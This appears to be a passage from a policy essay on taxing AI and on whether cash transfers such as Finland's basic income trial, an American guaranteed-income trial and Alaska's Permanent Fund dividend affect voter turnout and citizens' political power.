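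A charge on layoffs would probably delay job losses more than a percentage tax on tokens. Suppose AI can replace a worker who costs $60,000 a year for $3,000. A 10 percent token tax reduces the annual saving of $57,000 by only $300, while a one-off charge of $57,000 for dismissing the worker cancels the first year's saving. Ramzanali (2026) includes a layoff tax among the options in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. But employers may avoid hiring people they might later have to dismiss. Muresianu makes this complaint in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* about American unemployment insurance, which costs more for firms with a record of layoffs. A layoff tax also does nothing for young people whom firms never hire.

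Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework published alongside Amodei's essay, recommends rewarding firms that keep and retrain workers, and encouraging gradual rather than sudden displacement if unemployment reaches about 10 percent. Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, rejects any policy designed to slow adoption, and attributes part of Europe's and Japan's weak growth to their slow uptake of new technology. Gates accepts some loss of efficiency to keep people in work. He and Muresianu disagree largely about whether work has value beyond what it produces, which growth figures cannot settle. At the tax rates proposed so far, both the harm Muresianu fears and the delay Gates wants would be small.

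### The tax gap between people and machines

Gates also argues that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", because employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually write off a robot immediately. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni supports a robot tax for the same reason (Etzioni, in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*).

Payroll tax treats workers and AI differently, but the write-off doesn't. Muresianu points out that firms have always been able to deduct wages in full, but used to have to spread the deduction for equipment over several years. A recent law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, lets them deduct short-lived equipment in full straight away, and they could already deduct ordinary running costs such as tokens. Muresianu concludes that the tax code does not favour automation, but this ignores payroll tax.

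If Weinberg's figure of 10 percent is right, taxing AI at the same rate as employers' payroll tax would make a person cheaper only on tasks where AI, before the tax, costs more than 91 percent as much as the person. Income tax adds to AI's tax advantage, because workers need higher pay to take home the same amount. Suppose all taxes on work made up $30 of every $100 an employer spends on a person. AI that cost $80 would be cheaper for the firm, even though the person took home only $70. Taxing AI at the same rate as work would make the person cheaper on tasks where AI costs between $70 and $100 before the tax. Much of the automation in that range would be what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so". AI that cost $5 would still be much cheaper than the person after the tax.

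The economist Erik Brynjolfsson would rather correct this imbalance than tax computing power, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Cutting taxes on work would avoid counting tokens, but it would have little effect where AI saves human time and people check the results. With a 10 percent payroll tax, GPT-5 saves an employer about $60 of labour per task in OpenAI's test. Without the tax, it saves $55, which is more than 70 times the cost of using the AI.

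Ramzanali cites a 2020 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo to argue that American law generally taxes capital more lightly than labour. Ramzanali also reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta recently paid effective federal rates of between 1.4 and 7.9 percent, compared with a standard corporate rate of 21 percent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI paid no federal corporate income tax because they were not yet profitable. These low rates affect the public finances far more than they affect an employer's choice between a person and AI, since a tax on Microsoft's profits changes the price of its tokens only indirectly.

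### Revenue from a tax too small to deter

A tax far below the break-even rate can still raise money, and does so more reliably because few customers stop buying. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that Anthropic was on course in August 2026 for $65 billion in annual revenue. If all of that were taxable, a 3 percent tax would raise just under $2 billion a year, and a 10 percent tax would raise $6.5 billion. American payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, according to an official forecast reported by Bloomberg Government. Axios wrote that Amodei's 3 percent tax could one day raise trillions. Raising even $1 trillion a year at that rate would require AI companies to have about $33 trillion in annual revenue, roughly what the whole American economy produces in a year.

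The tax is even smaller relative to the revenue it is supposed to replace. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 reduced the cost of paid human work by about $55 a task. If nobody used the freed time for other paid work, a 10 percent payroll tax would raise about $5.50 less per task. A 10 percent token tax on the 76-cent AI bill would raise less than 8 cents. Replacing the lost payroll tax would take a token tax of about 700 percent. Employers would still use AI at that rate, so a government could in principle charge far more than anyone has proposed without deterring them. It would also recover some of the lost revenue through taxes on employers' higher profits or on whatever their customers did with the savings.

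The AI companies' own finances could limit the tax to a lower rate. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing the revenue of data centres at a low single-digit rate, and *Senator Wyden's AI Tax* (Michel, 2026) argues that this could take more than 100 percent of their profits. A 3 percent tax on revenue takes 30 percent of the profit of a company with a 10 percent profit margin, and 150 percent of the profit of one with a 2 percent margin. A company with a thin margin would have to raise its prices or close. Since AI is much cheaper than people for many tasks, most business customers could afford the higher prices.

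### Scarce chips

AI prices might not keep falling. If demand for AI outgrew the supply of chips, customers would bid against each other, and prices could rise towards the cost of human labour. AI and people would then cost nearly the same for more tasks, and a small tax might seem to have a large effect.

Imagine that every data centre is full and that the least profitable tasks cost $95 with AI and $100 with a person. A 10 percent tax would at first raise the cost of AI to $104.50, and employers would return those tasks to people. Chips would then stand idle, and their owners would earn more by cutting the price to about $86, or $95 with the tax. AI would do as many tasks as before, and the tax would come out of the owners' profits.

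A tax on scarce computing is therefore a good source of revenue but a poor deterrent to AI use, at least until companies can build more data centres. Scarcity raises profits above what investors need to make the investment worthwhile, and Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing that excess. If the tax took more than the excess, companies would build fewer data centres, which could slow AI more than any change in the price of tokens. Irwin and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how the burden would be divided between AI companies and their customers.

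### Moving production abroad

Restrepo, who teaches at Yale, told the Wall Street Journal that heavy taxes on computing could push AI development out of the United States, PYMNTS reports. They would also raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Irwin and colleagues reply that a token tax depends on where the customer is. A company that serves French customers from a data centre in Texas would owe tax in France, and would still owe it if it moved the data centre to another country. A company could avoid a tax on data centres or computing operations by moving them abroad. A token tax would also give poorer countries with no AI industry a share of the revenue.

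But customers can move too. An insurer could have a foreign subsidiary process its claims with untaxed AI and send back the results. Nobody has measured how often firms would do this, but the incentive grows with the tax rate. A 3 percent tax would hardly justify the legal fees of moving, while at 1,900 percent almost any firm that could move the work abroad, or run a model on its own hidden computers, would do so. The pressure to avoid the tax is therefore strongest at the rates that would otherwise protect jobs. Britain's carbon tax faced much less of this pressure because the country had few power cables to other countries.

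Foreign governments can also retaliate against a token tax. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs because most of the companies affected were American. Irwin and colleagues think that a group of countries acting together could withstand such threats, as the European Union did when it passed its privacy and AI laws. But those laws regulated how companies behaved in Europe, while a token tax high enough to protect jobs would also have to survive competition from every country that offered the same work untaxed.

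## Two cash experiments that measured voting: Finland and the United States

Some people who want to tax AI would use the money for regular payments to citizens. These payments would support people as customers, but might not make up for the influence they lose as workers and taxpayers. Voting is one form of political influence that researchers can measure. If cash makes people more likely to vote, politicians have more reason to look after them and keep the payments going.

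Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for a policy's effect on citizens' later attitudes and participation. The usual American example is Social Security, the public pension, which gave older people a strong reason to vote, and their votes in turn protect the pension.

Two randomised trials have tested whether cash payments raise voter turnout. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) covers a Finnish trial that removed most of the conditions from an unemployment benefit but barely changed the amount. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers an American trial that gave people much more money, without government involvement. Turnout rose in Finland but not in the United States.

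### Why a payment might affect voting

In most Western democracies, poorer people vote less. One explanation is that political activities such as following the news and going to a polling station take time and money, and poorer people have less of both. If this is right, the effect of a cash payment on turnout should depend on its size, with larger payments producing more voters.

Another explanation is that people learn about government from how it treats them. The benefit office may be the part of government that people living on benefits know best. The political scientist Joe Soss studied Americans on a means-tested family benefit in the 1990s. They were proud of mastering a difficult system but concluded that government did not listen to people like them, and they voted less. Lawrence Mead, by contrast, argued that requiring claimants to look for work draws them into society and politics.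 Both thought the conditions of a payment affect how people behave as citizens, whatever the amount.

### Finland's trial of unconditional benefits

In January 2017 Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, replaced the unemployment benefit of 2,000 people with a basic income of €560 a month. It picked them at random from about 175,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were on the minimum rate of benefit, and the law made participation compulsory. The two payments were worth about the same after tax, but the 2,000 could keep the basic income for two years even if they found a job or did not look for one. The 173,222 people in the control group could lose their benefit if they did not follow a plan agreed with the employment service, and it stopped when they found a job.

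In practice the difference was smaller. Many recipients also claimed other benefits, such as a supplement for children, that still required them to look for work. In the first year, 65 percent of recipients drew up an employment plan with a caseworker, compared with 70 percent of the control group. The employment service did not know who was in the trial and issued sanction notices to a tenth of the recipients, but the notices had no consequences. For many recipients, the main change was that they no longer risked losing the money.

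Finland held municipal elections in April 2017, a little over three months after the first payment. Hirvonen and colleagues matched participants to electronic voting records, which only some municipalities kept. The records covered 655 recipients and 53,867 controls. Turnout was 36 percent in the control group and 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients.

The researchers had expected most of the effect to come from marginal voters, people who vote in some elections but not others. They predicted each person's likelihood of voting from age, gender, education, income, occupation and place of residence, and divided the sample into three groups by that likelihood. The table shows their estimates in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error calculated from their standard errors.

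| Likelihood of voting | Control turnout, 2017 | Effect, 2017 | Control turnout, 2019 | Effect, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 20% | −1.1 (±6.5) | 38% | −4.2 (±6.5) |
| Middle half | 35% | +6.5 (±5.3) | 51% | +4.9 (±4.3) |
| Highest quarter | 54% | −1.0 (±5.7) | 69% | −1.0 (±5.1) |

The estimated 2017 effect in the middle group rose to 8.4 points when a different method was used to predict who would vote. The effect persisted in the parliamentary election of April 2019, after the payments had ended in December 2018. In the municipal elections of June 2021, the estimate for the middle group was 3.3 points, which could have been due to chance. The effect may have been fading, as one would expect if trust declines slowly, but the three estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

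### How much rests on a few voters

In a group of 655 people, 2.9 points is only 19 extra voters. The margin of error for the average effect runs from just below zero to about six points, so the effect narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. The effect in the middle group meets that standard, although dividing a sample into groups makes a chance finding more likely. But the researchers based their prediction about marginal voters on earlier studies of voter turnout campaigns, and the result also held when they divided the sample into equal thirds. The 2019 result is weaker confirmation than it seems, because it includes many of the same people, and someone who votes once is more likely to vote again.

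Hirvonen and colleagues note that 6.5 points is about a quarter of the turnout gap between unemployed and employed Finns (36 versus 63 percent). But the effect was that large only in the middle half of the sample. The average effect of 2.9 points would close about a tenth of the gap.

Hirvonen and colleagues compared recipients who stayed unemployed with those who found work, to separate the effect of money from that of conditions. Only those who found work gained much money, because they received €560 on top of their wages. Yet turnout rose by 5.4 points among people unemployed for more than nine months of 2017, while the estimate for people who had jobs for more than nine months was slightly negative. The researchers take this as a sign that the lack of conditions mattered more than the income.

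This is weak evidence, because the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The election was also in April, so anyone who found a job early in the year had received at most a few months of extra money by then. That sum, perhaps €2,000, is unlikely to turn a non-voter into a voter straight away, even if income affects voting over a lifetime.

Surveys from the last months of the trial give some support to the explanation based on treatment by the state. Compared with the control group, recipients reported more trust in parliament, politicians and other people, and a stronger feeling that they could influence social issues. The differences were fairly small, between 0.16 and 0.23 standard deviations. Only 28 percent of recipients and about 20 percent of the controls whom the researchers contacted took part, so respondents may have been unusually content or unusually interested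 in politics. After the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the people in the voting records, only trust in parliament and in politicians was clearly higher among marginal voters.

Trust alone cannot explain who voted. Turnout did not rise among the people least likely to vote, even though the basic income raised their trust in parliament to about the level of marginal voters in the control group. Hirvonen and colleagues suggest that each person has a threshold for voting, like the people in Granovetter's crowd, and that those least likely to vote were still below theirs. This is possible, but it implies that something other than trust keeps them from voting.

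### The American trial

OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation, ran the American trial in Illinois and Texas. Non-profits gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. They gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month, partly to keep them answering surveys. Elizabeth Rhodes, the trial's research director, said on Chris Hayes's podcast *Why Is This Happening?* that the average household income was a little under $30,000. An extra $12,000 a year would raise that by about 40 percent.

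Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that some recipients worked less. Labour market participation fell by 4.1 percentage points relative to the control group, and income from sources other than the transfer fell by about $1,800 a year. Subtracting that loss and the $600 a year that the control group received still leaves recipients about $9,600 a year better off. David Broockman, the political scientist on the team, said on the podcast that they also had more free time. Recipients therefore gained both money and free time, the two resources that are supposed to make people more likely to vote.

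Official records showed no increase in voting, which Broockman described as a "pretty precise zero effect on voter turnout". If income itself caused the turnout gap between richer and poorer Americans, $1,000 a month should have closed a predictable part of it. Broockman and colleagues could rule out an effect that large, though not every smaller one. Recipients were also no better informed about politics and did not follow the news more. The payments didn't change their trust in government or support for democracy.

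The researchers also interviewed 156 participants about every six months. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, almost all recipients said the money had not changed their political participation. People who became more active usually had other reasons. One woman started going to political events after making a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic.

Recipients did feel slightly warmer towards several groups and some politicians, including their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. Their ratings of their own and other racial groups rose by about two points on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers' explanation is that people in a better mood like everybody a little more. Broockman suspects that richer people vote more partly because their upbringing and education affect both how much they earn and whether they vote.

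### Explanations for the different results

Part of the contrast may be chance. The Finnish average is not clearly different from zero, so it would not be clearly different from an American effect of zero even if Broockman and colleagues had measured that effect exactly. The American trial could also have missed a small effect. If half of each group votes, a simple comparison of 1,000 people with 2,000 has a margin of error of nearly four points in either direction. Data on past voting would narrow that margin, but an effect of 2.9 points is still close to the smallest that a trial of this size could reliably detect.

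Another difference is that Finland registers its citizens to vote automatically, whereas most Americans have to register themselves. That extra step might keep someone from voting if their interest in politics has grown only slightly, but it cannot explain why interest in politics and trust in government did not grow in the US experiment.

The participants also had different relationships with the state. All the Finns were living on unemployment benefit when the trial began. The American plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, excluded people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing, because they could have lost that support if their income rose. This left out many of the people whose lives depend most on officials' decisions. If the state's treatment of claimants affects whether they vote, the effect should be strongest among them.

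A response may have been more likely in Finland because all the major parties initially backed the trial and claiming benefits carries little stigma there. Hirvonen and colleagues warn that people in a more divided country might react differently. They also suggest that money may have mattered less to Finnish turnout because Finland already protects poor people fairly well. But American income support is much less generous, and extra money did not raise turnout there either.

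Kela also told the Finnish recipients by letter that they had been chosen for the trial, but told the controls nothing. Being one of 2,000 people in a famous national experiment might make somebody feel noticed by the government, and that feeling would disappear if everyone received the payment. Hirvonen and colleagues reply that such a feeling should have affected all the recipients, not only marginal voters. That reply is unconvincing because, by their own theory, a general boost in motivation would mostly bring out people who were already close to voting.

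The two research teams also explain turnout in different ways. OpenResearch suggests that payments change political behaviour when people credit the government for them. Broockman supports this with research on two New Deal programmes from the 1930s. Voters rewarded the Democrats for jobs in the Works Progress Administration, which hired people directly, but not for jobs in the Public Works Administration, which subsidised private employers. But in Finland the control group also received government money, and about the same amount. If the basic income did raise turnout there, knowing that the government was paying can't be the whole reason, and relief from conditions or the feeling of having been chosen must have contributed.

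The American trial is good evidence that three years of extra money does not by itself make poor adults vote much more. The evidence that removing conditions from payments makes them vote more is weaker, because it comes from one trial with few matched recipients. Neither trial shows what would happen if the American government made the same payments as the non-profits. Researchers would have to vary the payer and the conditions separately in one country to find out.

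### Payments in Brazil, North Carolina and Mexico

In 2014 Maricá, a town near Rio de Janeiro, began paying an unconditional income financed by oil revenue. About 42,000 of its 165,000 residents now receive the equivalent of $35 a month in a currency they can spend only in the town. Araújo (2023), in *Mobilization versus Mitigation*, compared Maricá with other towns in the same state before and after the payments began, and found that the payments raised turnout by three percentage points. Turnout stayed level in Maricá while it fell elsewhere, so the payments seem to have kept existing voters voting and did not bring in new ones. Voting is compulsory in Brazil, but around a fifth of registered voters abstain, most of them poor.

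Araújo attributes this to the money, because the payment has no conditions. But the town's own government makes the payment, so the effect could equally reflect gratitude or a feeling of having a stake in local politics. The study also covers only one town, so anything else that changed in Maricá after 2014 could have affected the result. Comparing Maricá only with other oil-producing towns gave a similar estimate, which makes the oil industry an unlikely explanation.

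Cherokee families in western North Carolina have received a share of the profits from a casino since the 1990s. Holbein, Akee and colleagues found in *Show Them the Money*, an early version of their research, that an extra $4,000 a year noticeably increased voting among children from the poorest households once they had grown up. It had no effect on adults, whose voting habits appeared to be "locked-in". Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) report the same difference between children and parents in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*. Money may therefore affect voting by changing how children grow up, which the American trial would not have detected because its recipients were all at least 21.

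Some larger programmes have shown less effect on turnout. Brazil's national scheme, Bolsa Família, increased support for the governing Workers' Party among the poor without raising turnout, according to research that Araújo cites. Mexico's Progresa paid mothers whose children attended school and health checks, and it started earlier in some villages, which were chosen at random. Ana De La O reported in 2013 that the early villages had higher turnout in the 2000 presidential election. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera disputed this in 2020, and Araújo describes the remaining evidence of an effect as weak.

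| Payment | Who paid | Effect on adult turnout |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month in Illinois and Texas | Non-profits | None found |
| About $4,000 a year to Cherokee families | The tribe, from casino profits | None found |
| €560 a month in Finland, without the usual conditions | National government | +2.9 points |
| About $35 a month in Maricá | Town government, from oil revenue | +3 points |

The largest payment had no measurable effect, while the smallest had an effect as large as Finland's. A modest government payment also seems to matter in Alaska, where *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) found that an extra $190 raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The four programmes show no sign that turnout rises with the size of the payment, though they are too few and too different to establish a rule. *The Effect of Income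 on Turnout*, a preprint based on public salary records, likewise describes recent studies of windfalls as finding no effect on voting.

Acute hardship may be an exception, since Araújo cites evidence that people vote less when they are suddenly short of money. If so, the amount of cash could matter until people no longer worry about rent and food, and matter little after that. The American trial compared only two amounts, so it can't locate such a threshold. It also can't rule out another threshold at a higher amount, perhaps $5,000 a month, where Hayes expected enormous effects on people's lives.

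### Changing the rule and changing the amount

Meadows ranked the rules of a system well above its parameters. The American trial varied almost nothing but a parameter. One group received 20 times as much money as the other, and voting did not change. In Finland the government changed a rule and kept the amount paid about the same, and voting probably increased a little. Meadows would have predicted these results, although the Finnish evidence is too weak to count as strong support.

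Changing the rule was also cheap. The basic income cost about €20 million, but the government would have paid most of that in unemployment benefit anyway, so the net cost was €5.5 million. The net cost came from paying people who had found work, and turnout did not measurably rise among them. Hirvonen and colleagues suggest that a government could drop the requirements for unemployed people and still stop paying them once they find jobs.

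The Finnish recipients who stayed unemployed tried about as hard to find a job as the control group did, although critics usually worry that such a change would stop people looking for work. Many seem to have failed because their skills did not match the vacancies. If AI eliminated most vacancies, a requirement to keep applying would achieve even less, and it might still discourage people from voting.

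### Why recipients did not defend the payment

Recipients' votes can protect a payment only if the recipients support it. In the American trial, recipients didn't become more favourable to government transfers on average. There was some evidence that they came to see work as more important and became more willing to require it of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans. When interviewers asked which policies would help most, recipients ranked cash below cheaper housing, health care and education.

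Rhodes told Hayes that all of them said the money had been good for them, but many doubted that everyone should get it. They worried that others would misuse it, often with a particular relative or neighbour in mind. Some also doubted that the government could run a scheme as smoothly as the non-profits, which had paid them on the third Wednesday of every month without making them reapply.

Hayes pointed out that this distrust can sustain itself. Because voters suspect claimants of cheating, governments add checks and paperwork. The paperwork makes benefits slow and unpleasant to claim, so claimants think poorly of government programmes and are less inclined to support new ones. This cycle reduces support for cash transfers, and a larger payment would not weaken it. Removing conditions might weaken it, if doing so did not make other voters more suspicious.

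Finland's basic income had no chance to build a loyal group of voters. Support within the governing coalition weakened soon after the trial began, and it became clear that the government would not extend it beyond two years. Even if everyone on the minimum benefit had received the basic income, a 2.9-point rise in turnout among those 175,000 people would have added about 5,000 voters in a country of 5.5 million. That could decide a close local race but would rarely worry a national government.

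### What small trials cannot test

Only about one in 90 eligible Finns received the basic income, so nearly all of a recipient's friends and neighbours were still under the old rules. Researchers like this arrangement because it keeps the control group unaffected, but it also prevents a trial from detecting how people reinforce each other's behaviour, which matters most for conventions. If people vote partly because those around them do, paying everyone could have a much larger effect than paying a few. The effect could also be smaller if some of the Finnish result came from being chosen. Maricá, where a quarter of residents receive the payment, is closer to a realistic test, but it is only one city.

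Turnout is also only part of political influence. It could rise even as strikes became less effective and elections, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, decided less.

Both trials also took place in societies where most adults live on wages and pay taxes. The recipients were a minority and could expect to need a job again when the payments stopped. If most people depended on transfers permanently, a government that cut them would risk losing far more votes, but it would also need the cooperation of fewer workers and taxpayers. The trials cannot show which effect would matter more.

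## Alaska's yearly dividend and who controls a transfer

Finland's basic income lasted two years and the American cash trial lasted three, while Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. The money comes from an investment fund built on oil revenue. In 2026 each person received $1,200, about a third of what they would have received under a state formula that Alaska's politicians stopped following in 2016.

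### A formula that held for 34 years

In 1976 Alaskan voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals. According to Justice Winfree's opinion in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), they wanted to save for the future and to stop politicians wasting the money that was about to "flood" the state. The constitution protects the principal, the money paid into the fund, which the state may only invest, but not the investment earnings, which fund the dividend.

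The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid long-standing residents more than newcomers. The United States Supreme Court struck it down as unequal treatment, so everyone who qualifies now gets the same amount. The formula in state law is

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (fund income over the last five years) ÷ number of eligible residents

The formula pays out about half of what the fund earns, since 21 percent of five years' income is roughly one average year's income. Using five years of income also smooths out market swings. In 2016 the formula produced a total of $1.36 billion, which implies that the fund had earned about $13 billion in five years. Each resident would have received a little over $2,000.

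The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* lists every dividend up to 2024. The lowest was $331 in 1984 and the highest was $3,284 in 2022. Even modest sums help poor families, because a household of five gets five dividends. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* estimates that the dividend has reduced the number of Alaskans in poverty by 20 to 40 percent since 1990, although it has hardly changed the distribution of income.

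In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, which left $1,022 per person. Walker was trying to resolve what the state's attorney general called a fiscal crisis, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017). The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it did not vote on an override when it met in July. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators then sued, arguing that the law made the payment automatic.

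The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in August 2017 that the legislature has to approve the dividend every year like any other spending, and that the governor can veto it. Alaska's constitution bars lawmakers from reserving revenue for a special purpose. The court held that a 1976 amendment made an exception for oil money going into the fund, but not for investment income paid out of it.

In practice the legislature had approved the money every year since 1982, apparently because it feared an automatic transfer would be unconstitutional. The state's lawyers had warned of this in 1983. So the formula had probably never been binding, and lawmakers followed it by convention. As with the convention of human sign-off, the first to break it took a much greater risk than those who did so later.

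The delegates who wrote Alaska's constitution in the 1950s had a respectable reason to ban reserving revenue. They called the practice "a fiscal evil" because it takes spending decisions away from elected officials. If nobody could have touched the dividend, Alaska would have had to make all its cuts elsewhere when oil revenue fell.

### Bargaining over the amount

The formula is still law, and Governor Mike Dunleavy used it in the budget he proposed for 2026. Sabbatini, in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*, describes how legislators reduced the dividend he proposed. Dunleavy's dividend of about $3,650 would have cost $2.4 billion and used more than half of the state's budget reserve. The House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000. Six negotiators from the two chambers settled on $1,000 plus a $200 "energy relief" payment, which they could afford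 because war in Iran had raised the price of oil. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) confirms the total of $1,200.

Legislators would have needed a three-quarters majority to draw on the reserve for a larger payment but only a simple majority for a smaller dividend, so the voting rules favoured a low figure. Smith (2026), in *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*, reports that the budget passed the House by only 21 votes to 19, with the Republican minority demanding the full dividend and the majority preferring to spend more on schools and other services.

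Spending on public services is the main thing that lowers the dividend. The legislature set the 2025 dividend at $1,000 in the budget bill, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). The governor had proposed roughly $3,900. After inflation, the dividend was the smallest in the state's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), so it was worth less than the $331 paid in 1984. It still cost the state $685 million, more than any department except education and health.

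Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) notes that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years.

| Year without a state election | Dividend | Following election year | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,114 | 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | 2026 | $1,200 |

This pattern suggests that voters have some influence over the amount, because politicians seem to fear them more when an election is near. But three pairs of years are weak evidence. High oil prices in 2022 and 2026 would have made larger payments easier even without an election, and the dividend in 2020, also an election year, was only $992.

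### Does the dividend bring out voters?

Alaska pays most dividends in October, a month before American elections, and the amount varies widely. James and colleagues used this variation to estimate that each extra $190 raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. Most of the extra voters were young or poor. In an earlier version of the paper, *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout* (2022), they found little sign that the money helped people overcome practical obstacles to voting, such as travel. Survey answers suggested that the money made poorer people less apathetic about politics.

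The study's weakness is that all eligible Alaskans receive the same amount in the same year, so researchers have to compare one election with another. Alaska held only 11 elections for governor between 1982 and 2022, each with different candidates and economic conditions. While the formula applied, the size of the dividend depended mostly on five years of investment returns, which had little to do with who was running. Amounts chosen by politicians are less useful for research, because whatever leads politicians to be generous before a close election may also increase turnout.

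Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, avoided some of these problems by comparing Alaska with all the other states from 1978 to 2000. Each extra $1,000 of dividend, adjusted for inflation, went with a rise in turnout of 4.3 to 7.6 points, depending on the period. James and colleagues' estimate works out at 7.4 points per $1,000, so the two studies roughly agree. But Loeffler had only two elections from before the first dividend, and the estimated effect in 1982 is not very secure, because it rose from 8 to 18 points when the calculation allowed for differences in income, population and voting rules.

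One earlier Alaskan payment may have had the opposite effect. Loeffler reports that the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi studied a state bonus for older people who had lived in Alaska for at least 25 years, and found that applicants accepted before the 1976 election were less likely to vote in it. Mahdavi attributes this to people with money to spend putting their own consumption ahead of politics. The sample was small and unusual, so the finding does little to undermine the results for the dividend.

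None of these figures can apply to much larger payments. If turnout kept rising by 1.4 points for every $190, an income of $12,000 a year would raise it by 88 points. The American trial paid that amount and found no effect on turnout. Unlike the trial payments, the dividend comes from a government that pays everybody, in public, a few weeks before an election.

If a smaller dividend keeps poorer people at home on election day, politicians have less reason to protect it and may cut it again. This loop would sustain itself only if each $190 cut kept enough people from voting to cause a further cut of at least $190. James and colleagues estimate how a cut affects turnout, but not how lower turnout affects the dividend. That second effect must have been too weak to sustain the loop so far, since the dividend has gone up and down since 2016 without collapsing.

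### How redistribution shifts the burden

The state of Alaska has no personal income tax or sales tax. Smith reports that more than 60 percent of its general-purpose budget comes from the Permanent Fund and about 30 percent from oil. This makes it the closest American equivalent to the government that Kulveit and colleagues fear, which funds itself and supports its citizens from AI profits.

Sharing out the money would let people keep spending after they lost their wages. But the government would no longer need them much as taxpayers, and they would depend on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the state "would now have gained economic leverage over humans". The state would become responsible for keeping the economy aligned with human interests while its reasons to serve people were weakening.

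A cash payment therefore affects two balancing loops at once. Raising it gives people more power as customers but takes away more of their power as taxpayers.

Alaska's experience supports one part of this argument. Residents had come to expect the dividend, but the government needed the money and halved their payment in a single year. They had no tax to withhold in protest. However, elected officials made the cut, an independent court heard the case against them, and much of the money went to schools and health care that residents use. Pensioners are in a similar position, and their votes have protected them well. Kulveit's team would answer that pensioners are a minority in a country whose government still depends on everyone else.

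The power to withhold payments from individuals would be more worrying than a cut that affects everyone, because a government could use it to punish its critics. Alaska's rule of equal payments limits this danger, though the state withholds dividends from some people with criminal convictions. In September 2026 the Dividend Division began a process for paying back people whose convictions courts had overturned. This shows that a state can take away such a payment by mistake and that working courts can restore it.

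### Evidence from oil states and from Congo

Political scientists call a country that lives on income from oil or other natural resources a rentier state. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Low taxes and generous spending seemed to reduce the pressure for democracy, and oil money paid for stronger security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with those of every other difference between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark. They followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Some of their results pointed towards more democracy. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil's harm to democracy appears only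 from around the end of the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments took over that profit during the 1970s, and oil-rich autocracies afterwards became less likely to turn into democracies.

If Ross and Andersen are right, whether the government receives the money matters more than how much of it there is. That would be a problem for anyone who wants the state to take over a large part of AI profits. But their finding is mostly about dictatorships that survived. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. The United States would be in Norway's position if AI profits replaced its taxes on wages.

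The comparison with oil may still understate the risk. Even the richest oil state needs people as soldiers, police and officials, but AI could eventually replace many of them. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can also threaten to leave, so a government that depended on its taxes might have to do what the company wanted.

According to rentier theory, people who pay no tax also lose interest in how the government behaves. Jonathan Weigel tested the reverse in an experiment published in 2020. The government of Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of 356. Most residents had never received a formal tax demand. In the neighbourhoods the collectors visited, the share of people who attended a public meeting with the government or handed in an assessment of its work rose by about five percentage points.

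This supports the link between taxation and participation, but compliance rose only from almost nothing to about 12 percent, so being asked to pay, or a first visit from an official, may have mattered more than the money. Hirvonen and colleagues' results from Finland are open to a similar doubt, because recipients knew that the government had chosen them.

Alaska fits the theory less well. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and began paying dividends two years later, and Loeffler estimates that turnout then rose relative to other states. People may take an interest in a government that visibly adds to or subtracts from their income. If so, a dividend could replace some of the motivation that taxes provide, but it would not make the government depend on its citizens for revenue. That dependence is the more important half of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and turnout figures cannot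 test it.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

The 2026 dividend comes to $100 a month. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost

260 million × $1,000 × 12 = $3.1 trillion a year

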